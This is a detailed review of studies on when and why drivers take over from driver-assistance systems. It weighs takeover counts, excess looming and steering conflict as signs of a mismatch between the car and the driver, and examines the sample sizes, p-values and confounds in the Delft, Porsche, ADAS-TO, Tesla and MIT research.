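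These results support reading a takeover as a sign of misalignment, with two qualifications. First, many of the interventions were changes to the set speed, which a count of takeovers would miss. Second, about 85% of the speed changes on straight roads took the car above the legal limit, which the function is designed to follow. Those changes certainly show misalignment between the car and the driver, but few regulators would conclude from them that the car needed correcting.

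A correlation between drivers can't show what would happen if the car drove differently. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance. The participants drove the same simulated route several times, and after each drive an algorithm adjusted the car's speed profile in response to their interventions.

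The algorithm assumes that people react late and then overreact, so it adjusts the driver's correction instead of copying it exactly. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator from the 100 m mark to the 160 m mark. The algorithm stretches the correction backwards by half its length, so that it begins at 70 m. It then averages the driver's speed with the car's original speed. If the car would have driven at 50 km/h and the driver's adjusted speed is 60 km/h, the new target is 55 km/h before some final smoothing. If the driver is still dissatisfied on the next drive, another intervention moves the target again.

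Participants were more satisfied with the adaptive version than with the original and intervened less often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the car's behaviour themselves. But the simulated route contained only situations that the function was designed to handle, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a matter of preference. On a real road, they would first have to separate interventions made out of preference from the rest.

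Their paper also reports that, in the earlier commuting data, individual drivers intervened consistently at particular places, such as a few specific curves, but not at other places of the same type. The formula does not easily explain this. Perhaps those curves differed in some way that the researchers did not record, such as a poor view of oncoming traffic. Otherwise, the drivers' thresholds were less stable than the formula requires.

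### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou look for misalignment in the car's motion. They ask whether drivers are more likely to take over when the automation closes in on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would. They can therefore measure the mismatch in the seconds before the takeover, without asking the driver anything.

Their measure starts with looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap:

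looming = closing speed ÷ gap

Looming is the inverse of the time to collision. If a car is 50 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s, the time to collision is 25 seconds and the looming is 0.04 per second.

To estimate how a human would have braked, Wang and Zhou fitted a standard car-following model to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over and was still following the same vehicle. In the fitted model,

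braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

with speed in metres per second, the gap in metres and braking in metres per second squared. The model also includes a delay of about a third of a second. At a given speed and gap, twice as much looming produces twice as much braking.

Excess looming is the amount by which the actual looming exceeds what this model predicts. The calculation starts from the real situation one second earlier and simulates a human driver over that second, with the vehicle ahead moving as it really did. If the actual looming is lower than the prediction, the excess is zero.

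Suppose the car in the example is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the vehicle ahead at a steady 18 m/s. In the model, the simulated driver brakes at about 0.5 m/s². If we ignore the delays, one second later the simulated driver is closing at 1.5 m/s with a gap of 48.25 m, so the looming is 0.031 per second. If the automation has not braked, the real car is still closing at 2 m/s with a gap of 48 m, so its looming is 0.042 per second, about 0.01 per second higher than in the simulation.

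Wang and Zhou then examined 1,887 episodes in which a car with its automation on was closing in on the vehicle ahead. They followed each episode for up to three seconds, and 308 ended in a disengagement. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second, after adjusting for the car's speed, the closing speed, the looming itself and its rate of change. Disengagements followed about 1.8% of the quarter-second intervals in this sample, so 20% higher odds would mean roughly 2.2%.

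The association is fairly robust. The odds increased by about 12% when the researchers compared episodes from the same drive, and by 24% when they left out the five drivers who contributed the most data.

However, excess looming improves predictions only slightly. Wang and Zhou measured prediction with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen interval that ended in disengagement than to one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Adding excess looming raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. Most of the predictive power came from the other variables, which include how urgent the situation already was. The result therefore supports a modest version of the misalignment reading, in which drivers are somewhat more likely to take over when the car brakes less than the model of human braking predicts, even if the situations are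 otherwise about equally urgent.

The link between the automation's behaviour and driver takeovers remains an association because the researchers did not assign that behaviour at random. For example, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead might alarm the driver just as the automation falls behind the simulated human response, and the driver might have taken over however the automation reacted. The median speed also differed, at 17.2 m/s in the candidate episodes leading to a disengagement and 22.5 m/s in the comparison episodes, and the researchers used different rules to choose where each kind of episode began. They adjusted for speed, but other differences may remain.

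The model of human braking is based on drivers who had just taken over, and they may have braked harder than they would have wanted the automation to brake a few seconds earlier. The model also averages across many drivers, so a cautious driver and an impatient one have the same reference, although the same approach to the vehicle ahead might worry only one of them. A simulator experiment could avoid some of these problems by making the automation brake early on some drives and late on others, behind a vehicle that always moves the same way.

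## Do takeover counts match what drivers report?

One way to test the misalignment reading is to compare how often drivers take over with what they say about the car. In the Delft simulator, George and colleagues found no clear link between the number of takeovers and how well participants felt the car had understood them. Schwager and colleagues studied commuters at Porsche and found that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. Both samples were small and the two teams compared different things, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

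### The Delft experiment

The 24 participants were 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at the university. Many had little experience of automated driving. They wore a virtual-reality headset and noise-cancelling headphones and held a steering wheel that could push back. After four practice runs, each participant drove once with manual steering and eight times with the automation on. Four of the automated drives used traded control and four used haptic shared control, in random order.

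Each drive covered about 1.4 km of a two-way country road. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the other traffic at 40 km/h, so participants had to move into the opposite lane to overtake nine vehicles, while five others came towards them. The researchers varied the position of the undetected motorcycle so that participants could not learn where to expect it.

Besides the two statements about being understood and working together, participants rated five others after each automated drive, on whether they had enough control, understood the car's behaviour, felt responsible for the driving, felt safe and trusted the car. At the end of the session, they described situations in which they had felt each of these five things and others in which they had not.

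The data confirmed none of the team's three predictions about takeovers: that a higher count would go with lower ratings for being understood and for working together, and with a higher rating for responsibility. The experiment also forms a chapter of a doctoral dissertation by one of the paper's two lead authors. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, gives these results:

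| Measure | Rating | Predicted direction | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | Car understood me | Negative | −0.019 | 0.880 |
| Takeovers | Working together | Negative | −0.176 | 0.167 |
| Takeovers | Responsible | Positive | 0.182 | 0.90 |
| Steering conflict | Car understood me | Negative | −0.344 | 0.001 |
| Steering conflict | I understood the car | Negative | −0.130 | 0.203 |
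| Steering conflict | Working together | Negative | −0.110 | 0.307 |
| Reaction time | Sufficient control | Negative | 0.238 | 0.014 |

The slope is the change in the rating when the measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between drives. The ratings appear to be in points on the ten-point scale, so a slope of −0.344 means a drop of about a third of a point. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. George and colleagues counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

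### A doubtful p-value and an ambiguous formula

The p-value of 0.90 for responsibility is almost certainly a misprint. The slope for responsibility, 0.182, is about the same size as the slope for working together, −0.176, which has a p-value of 0.167. A slope's standard error, which measures how uncertain the slope is, can be calculated from the slope and its p-value. It is about 1.45 for responsibility but about 0.13 for the other two takeover results, although all three models use the same drives and measures. A p-value of 0.090 would give a standard error of 0.11, close to the other two.

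A misplaced zero is therefore the most likely explanation, though only the researchers could confirm it. The prediction would still have failed, since 0.090 is above 0.05, but it would have come closer than the other two.

According to the main text of both the dissertation and the paper, each statistical model contained all nine behavioural measures together, plus the control mode. Some captions in the dissertation instead show a formula with a single behavioural measure, which would mean a separate model for each one. The main text is probably right, because one of the dissertation's charts gives a single effect of control mode on each rating, whereas nine separate models would have produced nine effects for each rating.

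In a model with all nine measures, the slope for takeovers reflects the difference between drives that have different numbers of takeovers but are alike on the other measures, such as steering conflict, maximum torque and distance from the programmed path. These measures overlap because, under haptic shared control, a takeover is by definition the start of a conflict, and a driver who keeps taking over will usually stray further from the car's path. The slope therefore captures only what takeovers explain beyond the other measures.

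It is quite possible that participants gave lower ratings after drives with more takeovers and that the conflict measure accounted for the difference. The published slopes show whether a takeover count adds information about ratings after controlling for eight other variables. A carmaker that has only the count would want to know how it relates to ratings by itself. George and colleagues have made their data and analysis scripts public, so another researcher could fit a model with the count alone.

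### What the missing correlation leaves open

Failing to find a correlation is strong evidence against one only if the study would probably have detected it. The slope and p-value for being understood imply a 95% confidence interval (a range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.27 to 0.23. For working together, the interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.07, which includes slopes steeper than the statistically significant one for steering conflict.

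With this much uncertainty, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 0.35, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one half that size. To show that the relationship is negligible, the researchers would have to decide which slopes are too small to matter and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that range. If the range were a tenth of a point either side of zero, they would need around 150 participants making eight drives each, even if the estimated slope were exactly zero.

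George and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect many of the relationships they predicted. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

Even with a larger sample, the design would leave little variation in takeover counts to correlate with drivers' reports. Participants took over 1.37 standard deviations less often under traded control than under haptic shared control. A gap of that size between two equal groups of drives accounts for nearly half of the variation in the count. Because the models adjust for control mode, none of that variation can contribute to the slopes, regardless of how much of it comes from the different counting rules.

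Haptic shared control produced more takeovers, yet participants rated it about 0.8 points higher for working together, after adjustment for the behavioural measures. If takeovers were only signs of misalignment, the rating should have been lower. George and colleagues suggest that haptic shared control kept drivers more engaged, and they had predicted more takeovers for that reason. They treated a high count as a sign of misalignment when relating it to the ratings, but as a sign of engagement when comparing the modes. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the count alone is not enough to tell which applies.

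Within each mode, the automation followed a pre-recorded path, so it drove in much the same way every time. The statistical model also gives each participant a separate baseline, so the slopes depend mainly on differences between drives by the same person. If the car suited that person about equally well on every drive, much of the variation in takeovers would have come from something else, such as tiredness or how they held the wheel.

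Avoiding the motorcycle normally added at least one takeover to the total, whatever the participant thought of the rest of the drive. The motorcycle probably affected the ratings too, because someone who has just narrowly missed one may give the car a low score whether they corrected the car twice or ten times elsewhere. Every automated drive included such a failure, so the researchers could not compare the ratings with those from a drive on which nothing went wrong.

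The participants' written comments suggest another reason for a weak correlation. Some felt misunderstood when the car moved back into its lane too early, and one said that having to correct the car undermined the feeling of working together. These comments fit the prediction, but other participants felt understood when the wheel resisted little or when the car handed over control as soon as they intervened. Having to take over may therefore lower the rating, but a smooth takeover may raise it, and these effects could cancel out over a whole drive.

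Partly for this reason, George and colleagues suspect that drivers judge the car by particular moments, which totals for a whole drive are too coarse to capture. An exploratory result is consistent with this. Under traded control, participants felt better understood on drives with a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle, which measures only the closest moment. The researchers suggest measuring perceptions continuously, alongside what the driver and car are doing. That would avoid adding up very different kinds of events, although asking people for ratings while they overtake would distract them.

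Takeover counts may have failed to predict responsibility ratings simply because participants gave high ratings in both modes, which left little room for extra takeovers to raise them. Some said they knew they were responsible even when they were not actively controlling the car. The researchers had told participants before they started that they would need to intervene.

### Steering conflict as an alternative measure

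Average steering conflict over a drive was the only behavioural measure that related to a rating in the way George and colleagues had predicted. Participants felt less understood on drives with more conflict. The statistical evidence for this is fairly strong (p = 0.001). The team made 15 predictions about behaviour and ratings, and about one in 20 false predictions would pass the 0.05 test by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 15 to correct for this gives a stricter limit of 0.0033, which the result still meets.

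Average conflict reflects how strongly and how long the driver and the automation oppose each other, which a takeover count does not. Suppose that under haptic shared control one driver has ten takeovers, each a one-second push of 0.3 N m against 0.3 N m from the automation. Another driver has one takeover, a five-second struggle with 1.5 N m on each side. Conflict is the product of the opposing torques, so it is 0.09 during each light push and 2.25 during the struggle. Over drives of the same length, the second driver's average conflict is 12.5 times as high. If people remember how hard the car resisted them rather than how often they corrected it, the second driver should feel less understood, despite having fewer takeovers.

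The written comments support this. Participants said that strong resistance from the steering wheel made them feel misunderstood and that subtle guidance helped.

George and colleagues also predicted that more conflict would go with less understanding of the car and a weaker feeling of working together, but neither relationship was significant. For working together, the slope for takeovers was slightly larger than the slope for conflict. Conflict did better than the takeover count on one question, so the data don't show that it is a better measure in general.

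The link with being understood also seems to come mostly from traded control. In separate models for each mode, Suryana reports a slope of −0.435 under traded control and −0.044 under haptic shared control. Under traded control, the automation is supposed to stop steering as soon as the driver pushes, so the conflict presumably arose while its authority was falling or building up again, when a driver might be especially annoyed to feel the wheel pulling. Participants described the forces under traded control as more invasive. Under haptic shared control, some opposition is normal. Each model used only half the drives, so the difference between them is tentative.

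Under haptic shared control, more conflict was even associated with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control, with a slope of 0.392. Perhaps people feel in control when they push against resistance and overcome it. A designer who used low conflict as a general measure of a good partnership would have to explain this result. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis that tested many relationships without correcting for their number.

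Measuring conflict requires a record of both the driver's torque and the automation's, while a simple takeover count requires only a status log. The conflict measure also misses most disagreements about speed, as does a takeover count based on steering torque.

### Slow reactions and a feeling of control

George and colleagues found that people who reacted more slowly to the motorcycle gave higher ratings for sufficient control, the opposite of what the team had expected. The p-value of 0.014 is significant by the team's own standard but not by the stricter threshold of 0.0033, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

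One possible explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because haptic shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control than traded control. But the slope already adjusts for control mode, so complacency could still delay reactions among drives in the same mode.

They also suggest that a driver who reacts late has to steer harder, and that a big correction feels more like the driver's own doing than a small one. A gentle early correction and a hard late swerve each count as one takeover. If the swerve leaves a stronger impression, drivers could rate two drives with the same count quite differently.

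### A week of commuting at Porsche

Schwager et al. recruited 26 of their colleagues at Porsche and kept the data of 17. They excluded the others for reasons including poor-quality notes and faulty data recorders. The participants already knew the speed-control function. During their week with it, they made 165 commutes totaling 92.8 hours, mostly on country roads, in either a Cayenne or a 911.

The researchers asked participants to use the function as much as possible, to intervene whenever they wanted, and to hand control back afterwards. In spoken notes, participants described what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they wanted the car to do instead. Where a note was missing but the reason was obvious from the vehicle data, the researchers added it themselves. Participants intervened 3,335 times, an average of 20 per drive.

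The reasons fall into three main groups. The shares below give each driver equal weight, so that people with long commutes do not dominate.

| Reason for intervening | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The driver wanted the car to behave differently | 53.7% | Raising the speed on a straight road |
| The function was not designed for the situation | 27.7% | Braking where the car had to give way |
| The function had wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% | Braking for a vehicle it had not detected |
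| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% | |

More than a quarter of these interventions happened because the car had reached the limits of its design, most often at junctions or red lights. Someone who had only the total might mistake them for complaints about the car's driving. Errors in the data, the nearest equivalent to the missed motorcycle in Delft, caused about one intervention in eight. These errors occurred roughly once every 11 km, while the Delft participants met their motorcycle on every 1.4 km drive.

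Around a fifth of all interventions were changes to the set speed on straight roads. A takeover count would miss these changes, which are perhaps the clearest evidence in the data of what drivers prefer.

Drivers also differed widely. Six of them accounted for more than 80% of the times a driver delayed slowing down for a lower speed limit. Two never raised the set speed above the legal limit. Some of this variation comes from the routes, since drivers whose commutes have no sharp bends have no chance to correct the car in one.

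At the end of the week, participants rated their general satisfaction with the function on a five-point scale. Nine were satisfied, including one who strongly agreed with the statement, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. All 17 agreed that needing fewer interventions would make them more satisfied. Schwager and colleagues then checked whether the drivers' behaviour bore this out, using a rank correlation between satisfaction and each of eight measures:

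| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All interventions, per drive | −0.53 | 0.027 |
| All interventions, per minute | −0.60 | 0.011 |
| Within the design domain, per drive | −0.57 | 0.017 |
| Within the design domain, per minute | −0.53 | 0.029 |
| Outside the design domain, per drive | −0.30 | 0.244 |
| Outside the design domain, per minute | −0.32 | 0.219 |
| Average duration of a drive | −0.03 | 0.903 |
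| Average distance of a drive | −0.12 | 0.644 |

The last two rows are a check on commute length. Longer commutes give drivers more opportunities to intervene and might also put them in a worse mood, but duration and distance had little relation to satisfaction. A second type of rank correlation gave the same pattern of significant and non-significant results.

Despite the 3,335 interventions, the evidence is limited because each driver gave only one satisfaction rating. The correlations rest on 17 pairs of values, and most of the ratings fall in just two of the five categories. The correlation of −0.60 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to −0.1, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. The smallest p-value, 0.011, would also fail a strict correction for eight tests, though such a correction is rather harsh here because the measures overlap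 so much.

The participants were employees rating their own company's product, which may have made them generous. Generosity would affect the average rating more than the correlation. If everyone had added a point out of loyalty, the ranking of the drivers would have stayed the same. But the correlation could be distorted if the most loyal employees also held back from intervening.

The dictated notes could be a bigger problem. A typical participant had nearly 200 interventions in the week and was supposed to dictate a short report to a smartphone after each one. Drivers who intervened more had more of this tedious work, so some of their dissatisfaction may have been with the study rather than the car. The notes may also have strengthened drivers' memory of each correction just before the final questionnaire.

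The instruction to keep using the function probably also made the correlation easier to see. In everyday driving, someone who disliked the function could leave it off, and would then record few interventions and low satisfaction. A few such drivers would weaken or even reverse the correlation.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Delft | Porsche |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 24, mostly students and researchers | 17 company employees |
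| What the driver could correct | Steering only | Speed only |
| Question | Did the car understand you and work with you? | Were you satisfied with the function? |
| When the driver answered | After each drive of under two minutes | Once, after a week |
| Reason for each intervention | Not recorded | Recorded in the driver's own words |
| Main comparison | Between drives by the same person | Between people |

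The last difference may be the most important. For example, if Anna takes over about five times per drive and always rates the car around 8, while Ben takes over about 15 times and always rates it around 5, then more takeovers go with lower ratings across the two drivers. But when Ben takes over 13 times on Monday and 17 times on Tuesday, his rating stays at about 5. The Porsche method would detect the difference between Anna and Ben. The Delft model gives each driver a separate baseline, so it would mainly compare Ben's two days and find no link between takeovers and ratings.

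Both results could therefore be correct. Takeover counts might help to identify people whom the car suits badly, but be of little use for telling which of one person's drives went well. The Porsche correlation has its own weakness, though, because Ben may be a critical person who corrects every car and gives everything low marks. In that case the count reflects his temperament, and a better-matched car would not change it much. Temperament is less likely to be the full explanation, however, because in the later simulator experiment from the same group at Porsche, satisfaction rose and interventions fell when the car adapted to its driver.

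Satisfaction also differs from feeling understood. A driver can be dissatisfied because intervening is a chore, without having any view on whether the car understood their intentions. Someone who has to brake at every red light, for example, knows why the car does not stop. Twenty interventions on a drive to work could easily reduce satisfaction, but it is less clear that they would make the driver feel misunderstood. The Delft team did not ask about satisfaction, so their study cannot show whether it fell as takeovers increased.

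The analyses also differed. Schwager and colleagues correlated the count directly with satisfaction, while George and colleagues adjusted for eight other behavioural measures and the control mode. Schwager and colleagues' correlation might also have shrunk if they had adjusted for how hard and how long each driver pressed the pedals.

Schwager and colleagues knew the reasons for the takeovers, so they could also split the count by whether the function was designed for the situation. George and colleagues had no spoken reasons, but they knew where the dangerous motorcycle was on every drive. They could therefore exclude the takeovers near it and test whether the rest, which are more likely to reflect preference, match the ratings any better.

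## What else makes drivers take over?

Most takeovers in ordinary traffic happen when the driver wants to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction. Wang and Zhou sorted the 16,446 takeovers in the enlarged ADAS-TO dataset by what was happening on the road, and about 60% fell into one of these groups:

| What was happening | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning at a junction or leaving the through road | 4,192 | 25.5% |
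| Stopping for a traffic light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 15.7% |
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

Software flagged likely manoeuvres from signals such as steering, speed and indicators. Reviewers then watched the 20-second video of every takeover kept in the main analysis, leaving the 6,206 events described earlier.

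Even a planned turn is a misalignment in the broad sense, because the driver wants to go right and the car would have gone straight. But if the system cannot turn at junctions, changing how it steers or brakes would not prevent the takeover. The driver takes over because the system cannot handle the situation, as when the Porsche drivers intervened at red lights.

Lane changes are harder to classify because the log can look the same whether or not the driver objected to how the car was driving. A driver who pulls out to pass a slow lorry objects to staying behind it, but one who moves over for an exit may have been happy with the car's driving.

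Even people who watch the video sometimes disagree about which group a clip belongs in. Members of the research team relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Planned and forced takeovers

For the March version of the dataset, Wang and colleagues had tried to separate planned takeovers from forced ones with software alone. In a planned takeover, the driver ends the automation for a manoeuvre or a comfort stop. A forced takeover is a reaction to danger or a system limit, such as a vehicle that is too close, a sharp bend or poorly detected lane markings. Forced takeovers also include disengagements that the system starts.

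The software applies seven tests in a fixed order. They use what the driver did after the takeover, such as indicating or slowing to a stop, and the conditions before it. As soon as a clip passes a test for a planned ending, the software labels it "planned" and skips the rest. If a clip passes none of them, the software labels it "forced" by default, even if the reason is that it failed to recognise a manoeuvre.

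Four experts checked the software on 500 clips, using the video and the vehicle signals. They decided by majority vote and discussed any ties. The software agreed with them on 420 clips, or 84.0%. The published error rates imply these counts:

| | Experts: planned | Experts: forced |
|---|---|---|
| **Software: planned** | 238 | 26 |
| **Software: forced** | 54 | 182 |

(Wang and colleagues describe the sample as 250 clips with each software label, but their percentages fit a split of 264 and 236.)

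The software was wrong about 23% of the clips it labeled "forced" and 10% of those it labeled "planned". A researcher who used the "forced" label to find disagreements would therefore include many ordinary turns and stops.

The 84% agreement also slightly overstates how well the software identifies intent. The experts judged whether a deliberate manoeuvre followed the disengagement, which is largely what the software checks for. Their agreement shows that the software can recognise manoeuvres, but neither the software's classifications nor the experts' show what the driver was thinking.

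Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases in which a manoeuvre coincided with some risk. For example, a driver might move into the next lane when a lorry ahead brakes and the automation has not yet reacted. The driver has deliberately changed lanes but also corrected the car. Wang and colleagues regard such cases as inherently ambiguous without direct evidence of the driver's intent.

### Brake, steering or accelerator

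In the March version, the driver's first input was the brake in 39.6% of takeovers and steering in 25.3%. When the car is closing in on another vehicle, steering comes first even less often. Of the 308 disengagements in Wang and Zhou's analysis of excess looming, 209 began with the brake, 15 with the accelerator and 18 with steering alone. In another 54, the only driver input came more than two seconds before the disengagement, and in 12 there was no recorded input. Counting only steering takeovers would therefore miss most of those in which the driver disagrees with the car's braking decisions.

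Wang and colleagues interpret the large share of braking to mean that drivers mainly use the brake to deal with immediate risks. But many of these takeovers were routine stops for traffic lights and signs, which made up 18.8% of the enlarged dataset. If drivers began all of these stops with the brake, and the March version had a similar mix, the stops would account for nearly half of the takeovers that began with braking.

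### How urgent are takeovers?

Few takeovers in the dataset were last-second attempts to avoid a crash. In the 5,543 clips where the car was closing in on a tracked vehicle ahead at more than 0.5 m/s, the median time to collision at the takeover was 14.9 seconds, assuming constant speeds. Sideways errors were also small, with a median distance from the lane centre of about 16 cm in lanes 3.27 m wide.

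Wang and colleagues flagged a takeover as critical if the time to collision was below 3 seconds or the time headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed) was below 0.8 seconds. They found 285 such cases, 1.8% of all 15,659 clips and 5.1% of those in which a tracked vehicle was getting closer.

An AI model used three video frames from before each critical takeover to classify its cause. It attributed 223 takeovers to traffic, such as a slow vehicle ahead; 38 to the road, such as faded markings or roadworks; and 24 to conditions such as glare or wet surfaces. The critical takeovers are good candidates for misalignment, since few drivers would choose to be that close. But some may have begun when another driver cut in, which the automation could not have prevented.

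The filter probably misses some dangerous takeovers. It checks only the distance to the vehicle ahead, so a car drifting towards a kerb would not qualify. It also works only if the log contains that vehicle. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected using a wider set of warning signs, including hard steering and poor lane position. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared late or did not match the recorded data. If the log contains no vehicle, an analyst cannot calculate a time to collision, however close the car is, so the measure can fail in the same situations as the automation.

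The 749 cases don't give a better estimate of how often takeovers are dangerous, because the researchers set some of their thresholds to select the most extreme 2% of events. Those thresholds would select cases even if every takeover were safe.

Urgency can also increase after the takeover, so the time to collision at the switch-off doesn't show how urgent the situation became later. In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

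A calm takeover could be a planned stop, a personal preference or an early response to something worrying. If a driver brakes 15 seconds before a possible collision, nobody can tell from the recording whether the car would have braked in time by itself. Wang and Zhou likewise note that their data do not show how a conflict would have developed with the automation still on.

### Accidental takeovers

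Some drivers switch the automation off while trying to keep it on. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. All had access to Autopilot, and 82% also used FSD Beta, a test version that extended the assistance from motorways to other roads. Both were Level 2 systems that sensed torque on the steering wheel to check that the driver was holding it.

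Several participants had overridden the system by nudging the wheel too hard when trying to satisfy this check. One driver explained that this can happen in a bend, where the automation is already turning the wheel and nudging slightly too hard leaves the car without steering assistance halfway round. Another said it "could be a shock if you aren't ready for it". A third sometimes let a hand hover over the wheel to avoid switching the system off by mistake, which undermines the purpose of the check.

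These takeovers don't show whether the driver liked the car's path, but they would look like deliberate steering corrections in a log. They also depend on how the car monitors its driver. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, so the driver doesn't need to nudge the wheel to show attention.

Another driver described a more ambiguous case, in which FSD Beta jerks the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it, the hands resist, and the system disengages. The driver has not decided to take over, but may have good reason to object to the jerk.

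The interviews show that accidental takeovers happen, but not how often. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through social media and Tesla forums; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. People who join such groups may use the system more, and test it harder, than the average owner. The low rate in the Porsche study is no guide to the frequency either, because the function in that study did not steer.

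### Other reasons Tesla drivers gave

Participants answered open questions about whether and why they disengaged the systems, and when the systems disengaged themselves. The reasons they gave go well beyond the car's driving:

| Origin of the reason | Examples from the interviews | Does it fit the misalignment reading? |
|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Sudden braking, jerky steering, needless lane changes, hesitation at junctions | Yes |
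| What the driver expects it to do | Taking over before a turn across oncoming traffic | Yes, but the expectation may be wrong |
| The driver | Tiredness, being in a hurry, wanting to enjoy driving | Mostly no |
| Other people | Nervous passengers, impatient drivers behind | Partly |
| The surroundings | Snow, missing lane markings, potholes, roundabouts | Partly |
| The system's own checks | Ending the automation after speeding or inattention | No |

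"Partly" covers different situations. A driver who turns the system off because a passenger dislikes its jerky steering is responding to how the car drives, even if the driver is used to it. A driver who accelerates because someone is following too closely may have no complaint about the car. Steering around a pothole corrects the car's path, while taking over in heavy snow may just be a sensible response to the limits of the car's cameras.

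Some of these reasons reduce the number of takeovers. Nordhoff and De Winter also use "disengage" for drivers who leave the automation off for a long time. One participant's wife had said that using FSD Beta with her in the car again would be grounds for divorce. If the participant obeyed, the log would show no takeovers on their trips together, despite her objection. Similarly, a driver who stops using the system after a bad software update adds no more takeovers to the log.

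### Super Cruise and Autopilot in daily driving

Recordings from cameras and data recorders in cars give a less selective picture than interviews. In the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers record volunteers' everyday driving. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) uses 739 takeovers from this study. Eight men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise made 214 of them, and eight men driving Teslas with Autopilot made the other 525.

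The researchers grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the automation switched off. They used measures such as speed, braking and steering angle. Their method, hierarchical clustering, treats each takeover as a group of its own and then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The researchers decided by eye where to stop merging, which left four groups for Super Cruise and five for Autopilot:

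| Group | What the driver did | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Continued at motorway speed with little change | 143 (67%) | 324 (62%) |
| Braking | Slowed strongly from a fairly high speed | 52 (24%) | 119 (23%) |
| Accelerating | Sped up from a low speed | 12 (6%) | 42 (8%) |
| Evasive manoeuvre | Braked and steered at low speed | 7 (3%) | 25 (5%) |
| Right swerve | Steered sharply right at low speed | None | 14 (3%) |

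(The Autopilot groups add up to 524, one fewer than the stated total.)

In most cases, the driver took over and carried on much as before. One reason for taking over was an approaching exit. Where location data were available, about 40% of takeovers came less than a minute before the car reached a slip road or a minor road. Drivers in the braking group tended to be closer to their exit. With Super Cruise, braking takeovers came an average of 14.5 seconds before the exit, compared with 30.1 seconds for normal ones. These drivers were probably slowing down to leave the motorway, so their braking does not show that the car had been going too fast.

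Yang and colleagues attribute the accelerating, evasive and swerving takeovers mainly to unwanted actions by the automation in slow traffic. The car slowed by an average of 11.5 mph in the ten seconds before drivers took over from Super Cruise and accelerated, compared with 3.1 mph before a normal takeover. Autopilot turned the wheel more before these types of takeover than before normal ones. If Yang and colleagues are right, about 9% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 15% of the Autopilot takeovers fit the misalignment reading particularly well.

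Traffic is another possible explanation. A queue forces any car to slow down, and when it clears, a driver may accelerate even if they don't think the automation braked too much. The comparison does not adjust for this. The normal group could also include many takeovers by drivers who disagreed with the automation, since a driver who dislikes the car's position in the lane needs only a small correction. The groups are based on what happened after the takeover, which is often poor evidence of why the driver took over.

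Yang and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the sample, including its small size and the absence of women. The Tesla recordings date from 2016 to 2018, so Autopilot's share of swerves may be a poor guide to current software.

An earlier MIT study of Super Cruise divided takeovers into three levels by the driver's reason. Strategic takeovers concern the route or trip, such as leaving the motorway. Manoeuvre takeovers concern an action such as overtaking, and control takeovers concern immediate steering or speed. Yang and colleagues place their normal and braking takeovers at the strategic and manoeuvre levels. Nordhoff and De Winter also report that drivers in their own interviews and in the earlier study took over for manoeuvres the system could not perform, rather than to escape immediate danger.

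Pnina Gershon, who led that study, had expected drivers to switch Super Cruise on when it became available and off when they left the motorway. According to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021), they took control far more often than that. She called this "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system". In her interpretation, a driver who takes over to pass a lorry and then switches the system back on is using it well, whereas under the misalignment reading that takeover would count as evidence against the car.

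### Separating the causes in a log

The misalignment interpretation fits takeovers in which the driver is responding to the car's braking, its steering or an unwanted lane change, provided the system was capable of doing better. It fits poorly when the driver is leaving the motorway, stopping at a light that the system cannot recognise, or nudging the wheel to satisfy a hands-on check. Overtaking is ambiguous because the driver may be dissatisfied with the car's speed or may just want to get past another vehicle.

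Removing planned manoeuvres from the enlarged ADAS-TO dataset would leave about 40% of the takeovers, but the share that reflects disagreement with the automation could be higher or lower. The remaining takeovers include accidental nudges, cancellations by button and disengagements that the system started, while those removed include lane changes that drivers made because the automation was reacting too slowly.

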